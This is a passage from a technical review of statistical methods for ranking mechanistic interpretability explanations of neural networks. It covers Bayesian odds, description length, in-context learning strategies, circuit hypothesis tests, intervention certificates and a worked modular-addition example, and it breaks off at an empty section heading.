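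The split between descriptiveness and co-explanation also depends on how researchers record the data. They could record whether the first task failed and whether the two tasks had the same result. The explanation predicts the second record with certainty, so descriptiveness becomes −1 bit and co-explanation becomes zero, but the total is still −1 bit. Wojtowicz and DeDeo give a medical example in which doctors replace a patient's temperature with the difference between temperature and blood oxygen. The odds depend only on the total, but a ranking by co-explanation alone could change with the choice of units or labels.

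A definite prediction that comes true already raises an explanation's likelihood, so adding precision to the score gives extra credit for being definite regardless of the results. Wojtowicz and DeDeo treat any such credit as part of the prior. They also note that precision can count against an explanation, since the world may be less predictable than the explanation implies, and that one school of statistics prefers the least precise explanation consistent with what is known.

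### Explanations that are hard to vary

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take another virtue from the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that a good explanation is hard to vary. If someone can change its details freely and keep the same predictions, the details explain nothing. They define a score

hv(E) = log P(x | E) − k(E)

where k(E) is a measure of complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises this score.

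The score is the log-likelihood minus the complexity. If k is a description length and both terms are in bits, the score is the negative of the two-part description length, so rule A scores −86.9 and rule B scores −91.0. Being hard to vary is therefore not a separate criterion to weigh against posterior odds, though it describes a useful way to search for improvements.

Deutsch gives the example of a Greek myth in which winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad whenever her daughter visits the underworld. Replacing Demeter with another goddess changes neither the predictions nor the length, so it does not raise the score. Deleting the gods does raise it, because "winter comes once a year" makes the same prediction in fewer bits. The formula correctly gives the myth a lower score, but the higher-scoring statement is a bare regularity that explains no more than the myth did. Ayonrinde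 and Jaburi guard against this by separately requiring a valid explanation to give a step-by-step causal account.

The likelihood in the formula also covers only the data used to build the explanation, although Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that editing a good explanation should make it less successful on new data. Checking for a local optimum doesn't rank explanations, because rules A and B could both be hard to vary, and then only the values of their scores would separate them.

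### One number or several

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for keeping several virtues rather than combining them into one number. They hold that no complete list of criteria can establish that an explanation is right, and that each virtue is a separate sign of truth. Besides the Bayesian virtues, their list includes internal consistency, fruitfulness (success on data researchers didn't have when they devised the explanation) and appeal to general laws. They add that simplicity can mean having few parts, a short description or a short program, and that explanations may rank differently on each. People who want to monitor a model may also need a different balance of virtues from people who want to debug it.

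Wojtowicz and DeDeo, whose paper supplied the Bayesian definitions, take a more unified view. They treat the virtues as terms in one sum and trace typical errors of reasoning to giving some terms too much weight. A conspiracy theory, for instance, can connect many odd facts and so have high co-explanation, but its believers neglect the complexity of the plot it requires.

Some of the virtues don't need to be included in the total score, because researchers can simply reject an explanation that contradicts itself or predicts nothing. When one explanation is simpler and another fits better, researchers have to decide how much fit a given amount of simplicity is worth. Listing the virtues separately only postpones that decision, while a total score in bits at least makes the tradeoff explicit. Researchers disagree about what simplicity means, which is a good reason to report rankings under several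 measures of it, but each ranking still requires a total score.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also present a table that grades clustering, sparse autoencoders, circuits and compact proofs as good, moderate or poor according to how well each method takes account of each virtue. On appeal to general laws, for example, compact proofs are graded moderate and the other three methods poor. The grades are judgements made with a written rubric, not values computed from the formulas, and other researchers could reasonably grade some methods differently. Because the grades apply to methods rather than individual explanations, they can't be used to decide which of two circuits explains a network better.

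### Memorizing and generalizing

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) made the fullest use of posterior odds on trained networks in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They studied in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input. They trained small transformers on a fixed collection of D tasks and compared two strategies the networks might follow.

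In one setting, each task is an urn with its own mix of coloured balls. The network sees a sequence of balls from one urn and predicts the next. A memorizing strategy works out which of the D training urns the balls probably came from. A generalizing strategy assumes the urn could contain any mix and relies on the balls seen so far.

Suppose there are only two training urns, one with 90% red balls and the other with 30%, and the first three balls are red. The memorizing strategy puts most of its weight on the first urn and gives the next ball an 88% probability of being red. The generalizing strategy follows Laplace's rule and gives 80%. Both strategies apply Bayes' rule correctly, but they start from different priors over urns.

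Wurgaft and colleagues modelled the network's output as a weighted average of the two predictions. The weight on memorizing is its posterior probability for an ideal learner that has seen N training examples. The log posterior odds of memorizing against generalizing are

η(N, D) = γ N^(1−α) ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β

The loss term, γ N^(1−α) ΔL(D), serves as the Bayes factor. ΔL is the average amount by which memorizing predicts the training tasks better. In ordinary Bayesian updating, the total advantage would grow in proportion to N, but networks learn with diminishing returns, so the formula raises N to the power 1 − α.

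The complexity term, ΔK(D)^β, comes from the prior. It is shorthand for (K_M^β − K_G^β) ln 2, where K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorizing and generalizing strategies and the factor of ln 2 converts bits to nats. In principle, each complexity is the length of the shortest program that carries out the strategy, which nobody can compute in general. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated it by writing each strategy as code and data, running several file compressors on the result and taking the smallest compressed size. The memorizing strategy must store every task, so its file grows with D.

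The researchers fitted three numbers (α, β and γ) to the networks' predictions at some combinations of training time and number of tasks, then tested the fit on other combinations. A single set of these numbers covered checkpoints from 11 training runs. The researchers repeated this for networks of different widths, input lengths and task sizes, making 72 comparisons in all. They also directly measured how close each network's predictions were to each strategy, on a scale from 0 (generalizing) to 1 (memorizing).

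| Setting | Match with the network's predictions | Correlation of posterior with measured distance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | mean R² of 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | mean agreement of 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Balls and urns | mean rank correlation of 0.97 | 0.99 |

This is a very close match for a formula with three fitted numbers. It also accounts for a puzzling pattern in which networks generalize early in training and later switch to memorizing. At first the complexity term dominates and favours the shorter strategy. As N grows, the loss term overtakes it. Setting the odds to even gives the time of the switch:

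N* = [ΔK(D)^β / (γ ΔL(D))]^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio in brackets would quadruple the training time needed. The formula predicts that the switching time grows faster than the number of tasks. The networks matched this prediction except in the last two cases, where they shifted towards memorization more slowly than expected. Wider networks also memorized more, which corresponds to a smaller fitted β.

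#### What the odds rank

The odds in this work are those an idealized learner would assign to two strategies after seeing the training examples. They do not measure how confident researchers should be in an explanation, because the data in the calculation do not include observations of the network. Even odds mean that the network's predictions lie halfway between the two strategies, and researchers could be almost certain that a network blends them equally. In a comparison between explanations of a network, even odds would instead mean that researchers could not tell which one was right.

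Wurgaft and colleagues also inferred the strategies from behaviour, without examining the weights. A network could produce the same blend by averaging the outputs of two circuits or by using a single circuit that computes something in between, and both would match the formula equally well. The analysis therefore tests behavioural faithfulness but not explanatory faithfulness.

The fitted prior also limits reuse of the method. Compression gives the file sizes, but β determines how much a difference in size counts, and the researchers chose β to match the networks. That is legitimate for describing how networks learn, but a researcher choosing between two explanations of one network would need to fix β beforehand.

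Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they chose settings where two strategies account for most of the behaviour and modelled only inputs drawn from the training tasks. Very early in training, a network may do something simpler than either strategy, such as always predicting the average, and the formula does not apply in that case. They consider the link between file size and what is complex for a transformer a crucial weakness.

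### Complexity measured in the weights

Singular learning theory offers a measure of complexity that depends on the network itself. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, used it to explain the same switch from generalizing to memorizing. Their approach compares regions in the space of all possible weights, where each region contains settings that carry out roughly the same solution. Minus the logarithm of a region's marginal likelihood is also called free energy, but here a lower value is better. With n training samples it is approximately

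free energy ≈ n × loss + λ log n

where λ is the local learning coefficient, which takes the place of half the parameter count in the BIC. Carroll and colleagues estimated it by sampling weights close to the trained ones and measuring how much the loss rose.

The loss term grows faster than the complexity term, so the preferred solution can change during training. Suppose an accurate solution has a loss 0.01 nats lower per sample than a simple one, but its λ is higher by 20. After 1,000 samples, the accurate solution's loss term is 10 nats lower, but its complexity term is 138 nats higher. It becomes the preferred solution only after about 19,800 samples.

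Carroll and colleagues trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters on different numbers of linear regression tasks. Networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended up memorizing them, while those trained on 362 or more ended close to the generalizing solution. With between 16 and 128 tasks, the networks first approached the generalizing solution and then moved away from it. The estimated λ of the memorizing networks rose with the number of tasks and passed that of the generalizing solution at about the number where this pattern first appeared, as the theory predicts. Unexpectedly, the estimate stopped rising beyond 32 tasks, which may mean that these networks had memorized the tasks incompletely.

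The theory describes Bayesian learning, but researchers train networks by gradient descent, which doesn't always give the same results. According to the formula, every network should eventually switch to memorizing, but those trained on many tasks never did during training. Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorizing even with many tasks in the urn setting, so longer training might partly resolve the difference. The two leading terms also don't account for networks that memorize first and later find a simpler solution with the same loss.

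#### A property of the network

File size and λ can rank the same solutions differently. A program for the generalizing solution has the same length whichever network implements it, but the solution's λ depends on how many weight settings of a particular architecture produce it. Carroll and colleagues could therefore measure λ only in trained transformers, not for the idealized solutions on paper. Rewriting an explanation in a different notation changes its description length but not the solution's λ.

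Researchers cannot use λ to choose between two explanations of one trained network, because both explanations describe the same weights, which have one loss, one λ and therefore one free energy. For example, λ could not have separated the coset and matrix accounts of group multiplication. It can, however, help researchers choose a prior before they examine the network. If the memorizing solution has a much higher λ than the generalizing one in a given architecture, and training was short, they have a reason to expect the generalizing solution. The strength of that reason depends on how closely gradient descent resembles Bayesian learning.

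### How much the prior decides

No work published by late 2026 appears to assign posterior probabilities to competing circuits in a language model. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, the usual methods score every connection and return the smallest set of top-ranked connections that reaches a chosen level of faithfulness, generally at least 80%. They don't indicate how close other circuits came to being selected.

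Reasonable priors over circuits can differ enormously. Suppose a network has 1,000 connections, and researchers are comparing a circuit of 50 connections with one of 60. A prior that assigns equal probability to all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible circuits gives the larger circuit no penalty. Another prior assigns equal probability to every size, then divides it equally among the circuits of that size. Because there are far more circuits with 60 connections than with 50, this prior makes the larger circuit about two trillion times less probable than the smaller one, a penalty of about 41 bits.

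The prior that gives every circuit the same probability is a poor choice here because almost all possible circuits have close to 500 connections, which makes a small circuit nearly impossible in advance. The prior that gives every size the same probability fits better with the hope that behaviours have compact explanations. At an error rate of 1%, each avoided error adds 6.6 bits of evidence, so under this prior the larger circuit would have to avoid at least seven more errors than the smaller one to be preferred.

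The prior should also not favour an explanation just because it has many versions. Jafarian and colleagues prevent this by giving each family of models the same total prior probability and dividing it among the family's members. The same adjustment would suit comparing two kinds of mechanism when researchers have found many more circuits of one kind than of the other.

Priors on free parameters are easier to overlook, because they affect the Bayes factor itself. Rule A's hundred answers take 50.6 bits if its confidence could be anything from 0 to 100%, 49.6 bits if it must be at least 50%, and 46.9 bits if it must lie between 89% and 91%. The likelihood is 13 times lower with the widest range than with the narrowest, although the rule and the answers are the same. Doubling the width of a uniform prior adds about one bit, provided the well-fitting values were already inside the range. Researchers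 could make a rival explanation look bad by leaving its parameters very vague, or favour their own by narrowing its parameter range after seeing the results.

The dynamic causal models show a shift of this kind. Model 2's lead over model 1 grew from 3.1 nats in the earlier analysis to 11.4 in the later one, which raised the odds from 22:1 to about 90,000:1. The change of prior may not account for all of this, because the method of solving the equations also changed. Still, a reader who saw only one of these figures could not tell how fragile it was.

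Researchers can show how much a ranking depends on the priors by reporting the Bayes factor separately from the prior odds, repeating the calculation with wider and narrower priors on the free parameters, and stating how strong a prior someone would need to reverse the ranking. A 4-bit lead disappears for anyone who initially thought the losing explanation 16 times more probable. That is a modest difference of opinion, since two defensible priors over circuits can differ by 41 bits.

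## How many experiments a ranking needs

An explanation can also rank first because of which prompts researchers happened to use. Nearly every score described so far, apart from those based on proofs or exhaustive runs on tiny networks, is an estimate from a finite number of prompts and interventions. If a circuit gives the right answer on 92 of 100 prompts, the standard error is 2.7 percentage points, so its true success rate could easily be below 90%.

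Picking the best of several candidates makes this worse. Suppose researchers test 20 circuits on 100 prompts each, using different prompts for each circuit, and every circuit has a true success rate of 88%. Each circuit has a 23% chance of scoring above 90%, but the chance that at least one does is more than 99%. The winner's score is therefore too high on average, and researchers need to test the winner on new prompts to get a fair estimate.

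### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed a set of statistical tests for circuits. Each test starts from a null hypothesis, a default claim that researchers reject only if results as extreme as theirs would have a probability below 5% under it. In the three strictest tests, the null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit:

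- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full network are about equally likely to perform better.
- Independence: once researchers remove the circuit, the performance of the remaining network is unrelated to that of the full network.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit changes its performance more than removing a connection from a random path added to it usually does.

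Two circuits passed all three tests. Both came from networks compiled from programs, so the researchers knew the circuits exactly. A circuit for continuing repeated text passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for completing Python documentation passed only the minimality test. The published circuits for indirect object identification and Greater-Than failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the indirect object identification circuit and about half from the Greater-Than circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

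A circuit passes these tests when researchers find no defect, which can happen because they have too little data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss real defects. In the minimality test, testing 50 connections gives 50 chances of a false alarm, so researchers lower the false-alarm limit for each connection from 5% to 0.1% (the Bonferroni correction). This gives large circuits an advantage, because an unnecessary connection is harder to detect in a large circuit than in a small one.

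A circuit passes a more flexible test, called sufficiency, only if researchers can show that it is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits of a chosen size. With a sample of 100 random circuits, it has to be more faithful than at least 96 of them. The circuits for indirect object identification and Greater-Than failed the strict tests, but they did significantly better than random circuits that were 90% as large as the whole network, so they are clearly not random selections.

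### Checking results as they come in

Researchers often look at their results during an experiment and stop once the answer seems clear. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance, because each extra look is another chance for the interval to miss the true score. Asiaee (2026) therefore applied confidence sequences to circuit scores in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*. A 95% confidence sequence gives a new interval after every intervention, and there is at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true score.

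The tighter of Asiaee's two methods uses imaginary bets to construct an interval for the true score. For each possible value m of that score, a gambler starts with one coin and bets that the average result will differ from m. If m is the true score, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 coins. The interval excludes every m for which the gambler has reached 20 coins.

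Asiaee tested circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention layer, on indirect object identification in GPT-2. Each circuit's score was the share of the network's preference for the right name that the circuit restored. The estimated scores ranged from 95.9% to 97.2%. The betting method needed 357 runs to show that the 13-head circuit scored at least 95%, and 1,545 runs to show the same for the 7-head circuit, which had the lowest score. The simpler method, which ignores how much the results vary, could not show this for any circuit in 2,000 runs.

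Asiaee recommends ranking two explanations by testing both on the same prompts and interventions and analysing the difference, so that prompts that are hard for both have little effect on the comparison. In one such comparison, two simplified versions of an image classifier differed by an estimated 3.3 percentage points in how well they matched the original. The margin of error was 1.6 points with the betting method and 6.7 with the simpler one, so only the betting method could show which version matched better.

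### The price of a claim

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, worked out how many interventions a claim needs, which researchers can estimate before running the experiment. A mechanism, written θ, is the rule by which a system's state produces its next state. A claim has the form F > c, where F is a quantity computed from the mechanism and c is a threshold. For example, F could be a circuit's success rate and c could be 90%. An action a is one kind of experiment, and P_θᵃ is the probability distribution of its results. The information distance is

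D*(θ) = max_w inf_θ′ Σ wₐ KL(P_θᵃ‖P_θ′ᵃ)

where θ′ ranges over all mechanisms that would make the claim false, and wₐ is the share of trials that use action a. For any mix of experiments, the infimum finds the false alternative that is hardest to distinguish from the real mechanism. The maximum then selects the mix that distinguishes them best. D* is therefore the average evidence per trial against the closest alternative, measured here in nats. A deterministic network still gives varying results because each trial uses a randomly drawn prompt.

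A certificate at level α is a stopping rule that has a probability of at most α of ever asserting a false claim, whatever the mechanism. He and colleagues proved that if D* is zero, every certificate has at most this same small chance of asserting the claim, even if it is true and however many trials researchers run. If D* is positive, a certificate that is sure to assert the claim eventually needs an average of at least

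log(1/α) / D*

trials. At α = 0.05, the evidence against the closest alternative has to reach a factor of about 20, or 3.0 nats, and each trial adds at most D* nats on average. The paper also proves that researchers can approach this minimum when α is very small, without knowing the mechanism in advance.

For a circuit that succeeds 92% of the time against a threshold of 90%, the information distance is

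D* = 0.92 ln(0.92/0.90) + 0.08 ln(0.08/0.10) = 0.00237 nats

and the minimum is 3.0/0.00237, or about 1,260 interventions. The table gives the minimum for other success rates.

| True success rate | Information distance from 90% (nats) | Minimum average number of interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.0513 | 58 |
| 95% | 0.0167 | 179 |
| 92% | 0.00237 | 1,260 |
| 90.5% | 0.000141 | 21,200 |

Near the threshold, the information distance shrinks with the square of the gap, so a gap a quarter as wide needs about 17 times as many interventions in this example. With only 100 interventions, no certificate could establish the claim about the 92% circuit more than about 26% of the time.

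In practice, tests need more interventions than the minimum. In simulations with 42 candidate circuits in a small recurrent network, the method that He and colleagues recommend took a median of 5,810 interventions when the best circuit's success rate was 92%, and 83,700 when that rate was 90.5%.

The same formula gives the minimum average number of prompts needed to rank two circuits. Suppose only circuit A is right on 3% of prompts, only circuit B is right on 1%, and they are both right or both wrong on the rest. In the closest case where A is no better than B, each is the only one right on 2% of prompts. The information distance between the two cases is 0.0052 nats, so showing that A is better takes at least 570 prompts on average. If the percentages were 11% and 9%, A would still lead by two points, but the minimum would be about 3,000 prompts.

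### A stricter relative of the Bayes factor

After each trial, He and colleagues compute

E = R / sup L(θ′)

and assert the claim once E reaches 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level. R is the probability of the results averaged over all mechanisms, using weights chosen in advance. The denominator is the likelihood of the results under the best-fitting mechanism that would make the claim false.

R is a marginal likelihood, like the numerator of a Bayes factor, but it averages over every mechanism, including those that would make the claim false. The larger difference is in the denominator, which uses the best false alternative, whereas a Bayes factor would average over the false alternatives.

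The Bayes factor and E can give very different results. Suppose a circuit succeeds in 96 of 100 interventions, and the prior gives equal weight to every success rate from 0 to 100%. The Bayes factor for a rate above 90% against a rate of 90% or less is about 400 to 1, mainly because most of the lower rates make 96 successes almost impossible. But E is only 0.62, because it uses only the rate of 90% or less that best fits the data, which is exactly 90%. After 100 interventions, E is at least 20 only if 99 or more have succeeded.

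This strictness provides an error guarantee that holds for any prior, which a Bayes factor does not. Badly chosen weights in R can delay a certificate, but they cannot raise the chance of asserting a false claim above α.

However, E does not include prior odds, so a value of 20 does not mean a claim is 95% likely to be true. If researchers test 1,000 claims, of which only 10 are true, and certify those that reach 20, they could certify up to about 50 false claims on average and at most 10 true ones.

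### Two networks with the same behaviour

He and colleagues built two networks whose information distance is exactly zero when researchers observe only behaviour. In the recurrent network, each of four units signals whether an odd number of the other three are on, with occasional random errors. In the feed-forward network, each unit in a chain copies the one before it, also with errors. The researchers set an input unit and read an output unit two steps later. In both networks, the output matches the input with probability 57.8%, whatever the initial state of the other units.

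The claim was that the network has integrated information above zero. This quantity, taken from a theory of consciousness, roughly measures how much of a system's influence over its own states is lost when the system is cut into parts in the least damaging way. It is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain. The trial results have the same distribution in both networks, so no number of these trials can establish the claim.

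Recording internal units solves the problem. The expected evidence for the recurrent network reaches 20 to 1 after about 17 trials with one well-chosen unit, or about four trials with all four units. The networks also behave differently if researchers read the output after one or three steps instead of two. Researchers should therefore check that an experiment can separate two explanations before they increase the sample size.

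### Ten training runs of one language model

To study circuits in language models, He and colleagues used interchange interventions, which replace the values of a set of attention heads at the end of one prompt with their values from a second prompt that has a different correct answer. The intervention succeeds if the model then prefers the second prompt's answer. A set of heads is sufficient if the intervention succeeds on more than 90% of prompts.

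They applied this test to ten training runs of Pythia-160m that differed only in their random seed. All ten models performed indirect object identification with 91% to 99% accuracy. One head was sufficient in two of the models, four models needed two heads, and three needed three. In the tenth, no pair was sufficient, and the smallest sufficient set they found had five heads. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the size of a model's circuit, and an explanation that is right for one run can be wrong for another.

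The circuit can also change during training while accuracy stays about the same. In the run the researchers followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% after step 20,000. Over the same period, the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the smallest sufficient set they found grew from one head to five.

#### False claims from small samples

Researchers commonly test circuits on a batch of prompts and accept a claim if a circuit's score is above a threshold. He et al. measured how often this leads to false claims in six GPT-2 models, using true success rates they had computed for a fixed set of prompts. When the best candidate was half a percentage point below the threshold, testing every candidate on 100 prompts led to a false claim 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, the rate was still 16%. Using their certificates led to no false claims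 in 3,600 trials.

In the Pythia models, testing on 100 prompts also gave a false result 38% of the time for claims that were false by at most two percentage points, and 12% of the time across all 855 false claims about these models. The overall rate was about 18% when the researchers instead used the scores from the 256 prompts on which their search had compared the candidates. It was higher despite the larger number of prompts because the search had favoured sets that happened to do well on them.

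### Certificates for circuits found by a search

He and colleagues avoid this inflation by counting only the interventions they make after the search proposes a candidate. They also multiply each candidate's evidence by a weight fixed at that point. The weights are 1/2 for the first candidate, 1/6 for the second, 1/12 for the third and so on, and never add up to more than one. To reach the required total of 20 by itself, the first candidate needs evidence of 40 to 1 and the tenth needs 2,200 to 1. If every possible set had the same weight, a candidate from the largest class they searched, with about 10²⁶ sets, would need evidence of about 2 × 10²⁷ to 1.

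Tests of the method covered seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters and three tasks: indirect object identification, recall of capital cities and multiple-choice questions. The claims, the candidate circuits and the predicted number of interventions were recorded before the first live intervention on each model and task. The method then certified 220 of the 223 claims tested, using between 32 and 45,329 interventions for each. The number of interventions was within the predicted range for 89% of the certified claims. All the certified circuits also exceeded their thresholds on separate prompts.

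All three failures involved a threshold of 98%, and the sets the researchers tested most succeeded 98.04% to 98.10% of the time. The budget was 200,000 interventions per claim. According to the formula, even a true rate of 98.10% would require at least 115,000 interventions on average, and a rate of 98.04% would require more than 700,000.

These counts cover checking a circuit but not finding it. The certificates used about 335,000 live interventions in total, while the search and pilot tests before them used 8 million interventions of a kind that takes less compute. Among the true claims about the Pythia models, the 1% that needed the most experiments accounted for 54% of the total minimum number of experiments. Researchers who run the same number of experiments on every claim should therefore expect to leave some true claims unsettled.

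### Why "no smaller set" costs more

Researchers can show that some set of k heads is sufficient by finding and testing just one such set, but to show that no smaller set is sufficient, they have to rule out every smaller set. The minimum number of experiments for this is the sum of the numbers needed to rule out each one.

One of the models, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, has 576 attention heads. He and colleagues needed only 100 interventions to certify that some set of three heads was sufficient for recalling capitals. Ruling out each head on its own took 1,152 interventions, and ruling out all 165,600 pairs took 331,456. That is about two per pair, because two failures in a row were enough to reject a pair. A pair that succeeded at least 90% of the time would fail twice in a row at most 1% of the time.

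The researchers did not need a Bonferroni correction for the number of pairs. If the claim is false, at least one pair is sufficient, and they would have to reject that pair by mistake to assert the claim.

They certified the exact size of the circuit in only six of the 16 combinations of model and task. This matters for rankings based on simplicity, because it is harder to show that a circuit is the smallest than to show that it is sufficient. A researcher who has shown only that three heads are sufficient has not ruled out a simpler explanation with two.

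### Sufficient circuits and good explanations

A certificate of sufficiency shows that a circuit passes a particular test on a particular mix of prompts, not that it is the best explanation. Chen and colleagues found two circuits in GPT-2 that barely overlap, and researchers could probably certify both. A certificate also doesn't establish what the parts of a circuit compute. The matrix and coset accounts of group multiplication describe the same neurons, so showing that those neurons are sufficient would support both accounts equally.

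Asiaee similarly distinguishes estimating a score reliably from knowing that the score captures the right causal structure. More trials improve only the estimate, so they cannot correct a ranking that is wrong because the intervention distorts the network.

A claim can also be true and explain nothing. He et al. tested the claim that removing some single direction from a model's activations makes it refuse fewer than 10% of harmful requests. They certified the claim in five models that normally refused 65% to 91% of these requests, using 120 to 200 live trials for each, which is good evidence that refusal in those models depends on the direction removed. They also certified it, with 120 trials, in a model that refused only 6% of the requests even without the intervention. Because that model already met the threshold, the certificate is no evidence that the direction controls refusal there.

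## One comparison worked from start to finish

This example uses an invented network that adds two digits modulo 10, meaning it outputs the last digit of their sum. Given 7 and 8, it should output 5. The network is right on 97 of the 100 possible inputs. Its numbers are made up, but the calculations would be the same for a real network.

### A rule against a lookup table

One candidate is a lookup table of the network's 100 outputs. Each output is one of ten digits, so it takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. The other candidate is the rule "output the last digit of the sum" plus a list of exceptions. The rule itself takes an assumed 40 bits.

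The exceptions add three more items. The number of errors could be anything from 0 to 100, so stating it takes log₂ 101 bits. There are 161,700 ways to choose three inputs out of 100. *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* encodes such a choice by listing all the possibilities in a fixed order and sending the position of the right one, which here takes log₂ 161,700 bits. Each wrong output is one of nine digits, so the three together take 3 × log₂ 9 bits.

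| Bits for | Lookup table | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| The table or rule | 332.2 | 40.0 |
| How many errors there are | 0 | 6.7 |
| Where they fall | 0 | 17.3 |
| What the outputs were | 0 | 9.5 |
| Total | 332.2 | 73.5 |

The rule wins by 258.7 bits, or posterior odds of about 10⁷⁸ to 1. A Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior on the error rate would give the same total, because the marginal likelihood of three errors in those positions corresponds to 24.0 bits, exactly what the table gives for their number and position.

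This ranking hardly depends on the assumed 40 bits, because the rule would still have the lowest total if it took 298 bits. The ranking would hold even if the rule made 60 errors, since its total would then be 330.3 bits, slightly less than the lookup table's. But a rule that is right on only 40% of inputs describes a network poorly, so researchers should report the error count as well as the ranking.

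Researchers should also report whether an explanation predicts the network's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) measures a circuit's agreement with the model separately on prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. The rule agrees with the invented network on all 97 right answers and on none of the three errors. An explanation that also predicted the errors would need no list of exceptions, so it would score better than the rule if it were less than 33.5 bits longer.

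### Two mechanisms with the same outputs

The rule describes what the network does but not how. Suppose two mechanisms, A and C, could each carry out the addition. Both predict the correct sum on every input, so both fail to predict the network's three errors and give the 100 outputs the same likelihood. The Bayes factor is 1, and running the network again on the same inputs cannot change it. In He and colleagues' terms, the information distance between the mechanisms is zero when researchers observe only behaviour.

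C's description is 30 bits shorter, so before any intervention the odds are about a billion to 1 in its favor. This advantage comes entirely from the choice of description language.

Real networks pose the same problem. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two mechanisms that networks learn for modular addition. Both place the numbers around a circle. The Clock algorithm adds the two angles, like moving a clock's hand forward, while the Pizza algorithm averages the two points and finds the answer from the direction of the average. The algorithm a network learns can change abruptly with its width or attention strength, and some networks run several imperfect copies of Pizza in parallel.

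Looking inside the network helps only if researchers choose an informative measurement. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the patterns expected from Clock explain 81% of the variance in artificial Pizza data, and vice versa. A high share of explained variance is therefore weak evidence for either mechanism.

The average of two points on the circle lies closer to the centre when the points are far apart, so a Pizza network's score for the right answer depends strongly on the difference between the two inputs, while a Clock network's score should hardly depend on it. To test this more specific prediction, researchers can hold the difference fixed and measure how much of the score's variation remains. *The Clock and the Pizza* reports 85% for a Clock network and 17% for a Pizza network. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, the figure was between 97.6% and 99.0% for every trained network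 tested this way, which clearly fits the Clock prediction.

### Adding interventions

For the invented network, researchers choose interventions with a yes-or-no result, such as whether the output changes when they replace a certain group of activations. A predicts 95% of the results correctly and C predicts 80%. Each mechanism states its predictions with a confidence equal to its success rate, which the researchers estimated in earlier runs. The average code length is then 0.286 bits per result for A and 0.722 for C, so each intervention favours A by 0.436 bits on average. After n interventions, A's lead in bits is

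0.436 n − 30

*Bayesian symbolic regression* (2025), a paper on discovering equations from data, weighs an equation's complexity against its fit in the same way. A lead of L bits corresponds to posterior odds of 2^L.

| Interventions | Evidence for A (bits) | Leader | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | C by 30.0 bits | 1.1 billion to 1 for C |
| 20 | 8.7 | C by 21.3 bits | 2.6 million to 1 for C |
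| 69 | 30.1 | almost a tie | about even |
| 100 | 43.6 | A by 13.6 bits | 12,000 to 1 for A |
| 200 | 87.1 | A by 57.1 bits | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1 for A |

A researcher with correct arithmetic would report overwhelming odds for C after stopping at 20 interventions, but for A after stopping at 200. The 20 interventions provide 8.7 bits of evidence for A, which is too little to outweigh the prior favoring C.

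These leads are averages, and individual samples vary widely. If A's and C's errors are independent, the lead after 69 interventions has a standard deviation of about 10 bits. A and C tie on average at that point, but about a third of such samples would give odds of more than 1,000 to 1 for one mechanism or the other. After 200 interventions the standard deviation is about 17 bits, less than a third of A's lead, so sampling variation alone is unlikely to reverse the ranking.

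Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found the same instability in published work. They used the bootstrap, which repeats an analysis on random samples drawn with replacement from the original data. In a study of three brain regions that process speech, the original analysis gave a 100% probability that sound enters through one particular region, but some bootstrap samples gave conclusive evidence for a different region. In a comparison of nine economic models, one model had a probability of 99%. Only 35% of the bootstrap samples gave any model more than 99%, and the winners in those samples included five different models. Extreme odds are therefore poor evidence that a new sample would produce the same winner.

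### Changing one choice at a time

The table shows how the ranking of A and C responds when researchers change one choice and leave everything else alone.

| Change | After 20 interventions | After 200 interventions |
|---|---|---|
| None | C by 21.3 bits | A by 57.1 |
| A language in which A and C are equally long | A by 8.7 | A by 87.1 |
| An error rate of 5% for both mechanisms | C by 17.3 | A by 97.4 |
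| An error rate of 20% for both mechanisms | C by 24.0 | A by 30.0 |
| Only one distinct intervention in every ten | C by 29.1 | C by 21.3 |
| A replacement method that favours C | C by 38.2 | C by 112.5 |

#### The description language

An arbitrary choice, such as the order of a list, can create a 30-bit advantage. Grünwald gives a simple code for whole numbers in which the number k takes 2 log₂ k + 1 bits. If a language numbers the possible mechanisms with C first and A 32,768th, C takes 1 bit and A takes 31. A code that treats all 32,768 positions equally takes 15 bits for each, so C no longer has an advantage.

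*Does Compression Imply Generalization* points out that a two-part code has to round a model's parameters, which affects the balance between length and fit. If A's extra 30 bits were three 10-bit constants, and 4-bit constants would predict the interventions equally well, C's advantage would shrink to 12 bits, and the tie would come after about 28 interventions instead of 69.

The result after 20 interventions depends entirely on such choices, but after 200, C would score better than A only if it were more than 87 bits shorter.

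#### The error model

The original calculation gives C's predictions only 80% confidence. If both mechanisms use an error rate of 5%, A's lead grows because each error counts for more. If both use 20%, they tie after 100 interventions instead of 69. The same mechanism wins after 200 interventions in each case, but its lead ranges from 30 to 97 bits.

#### Repeated interventions

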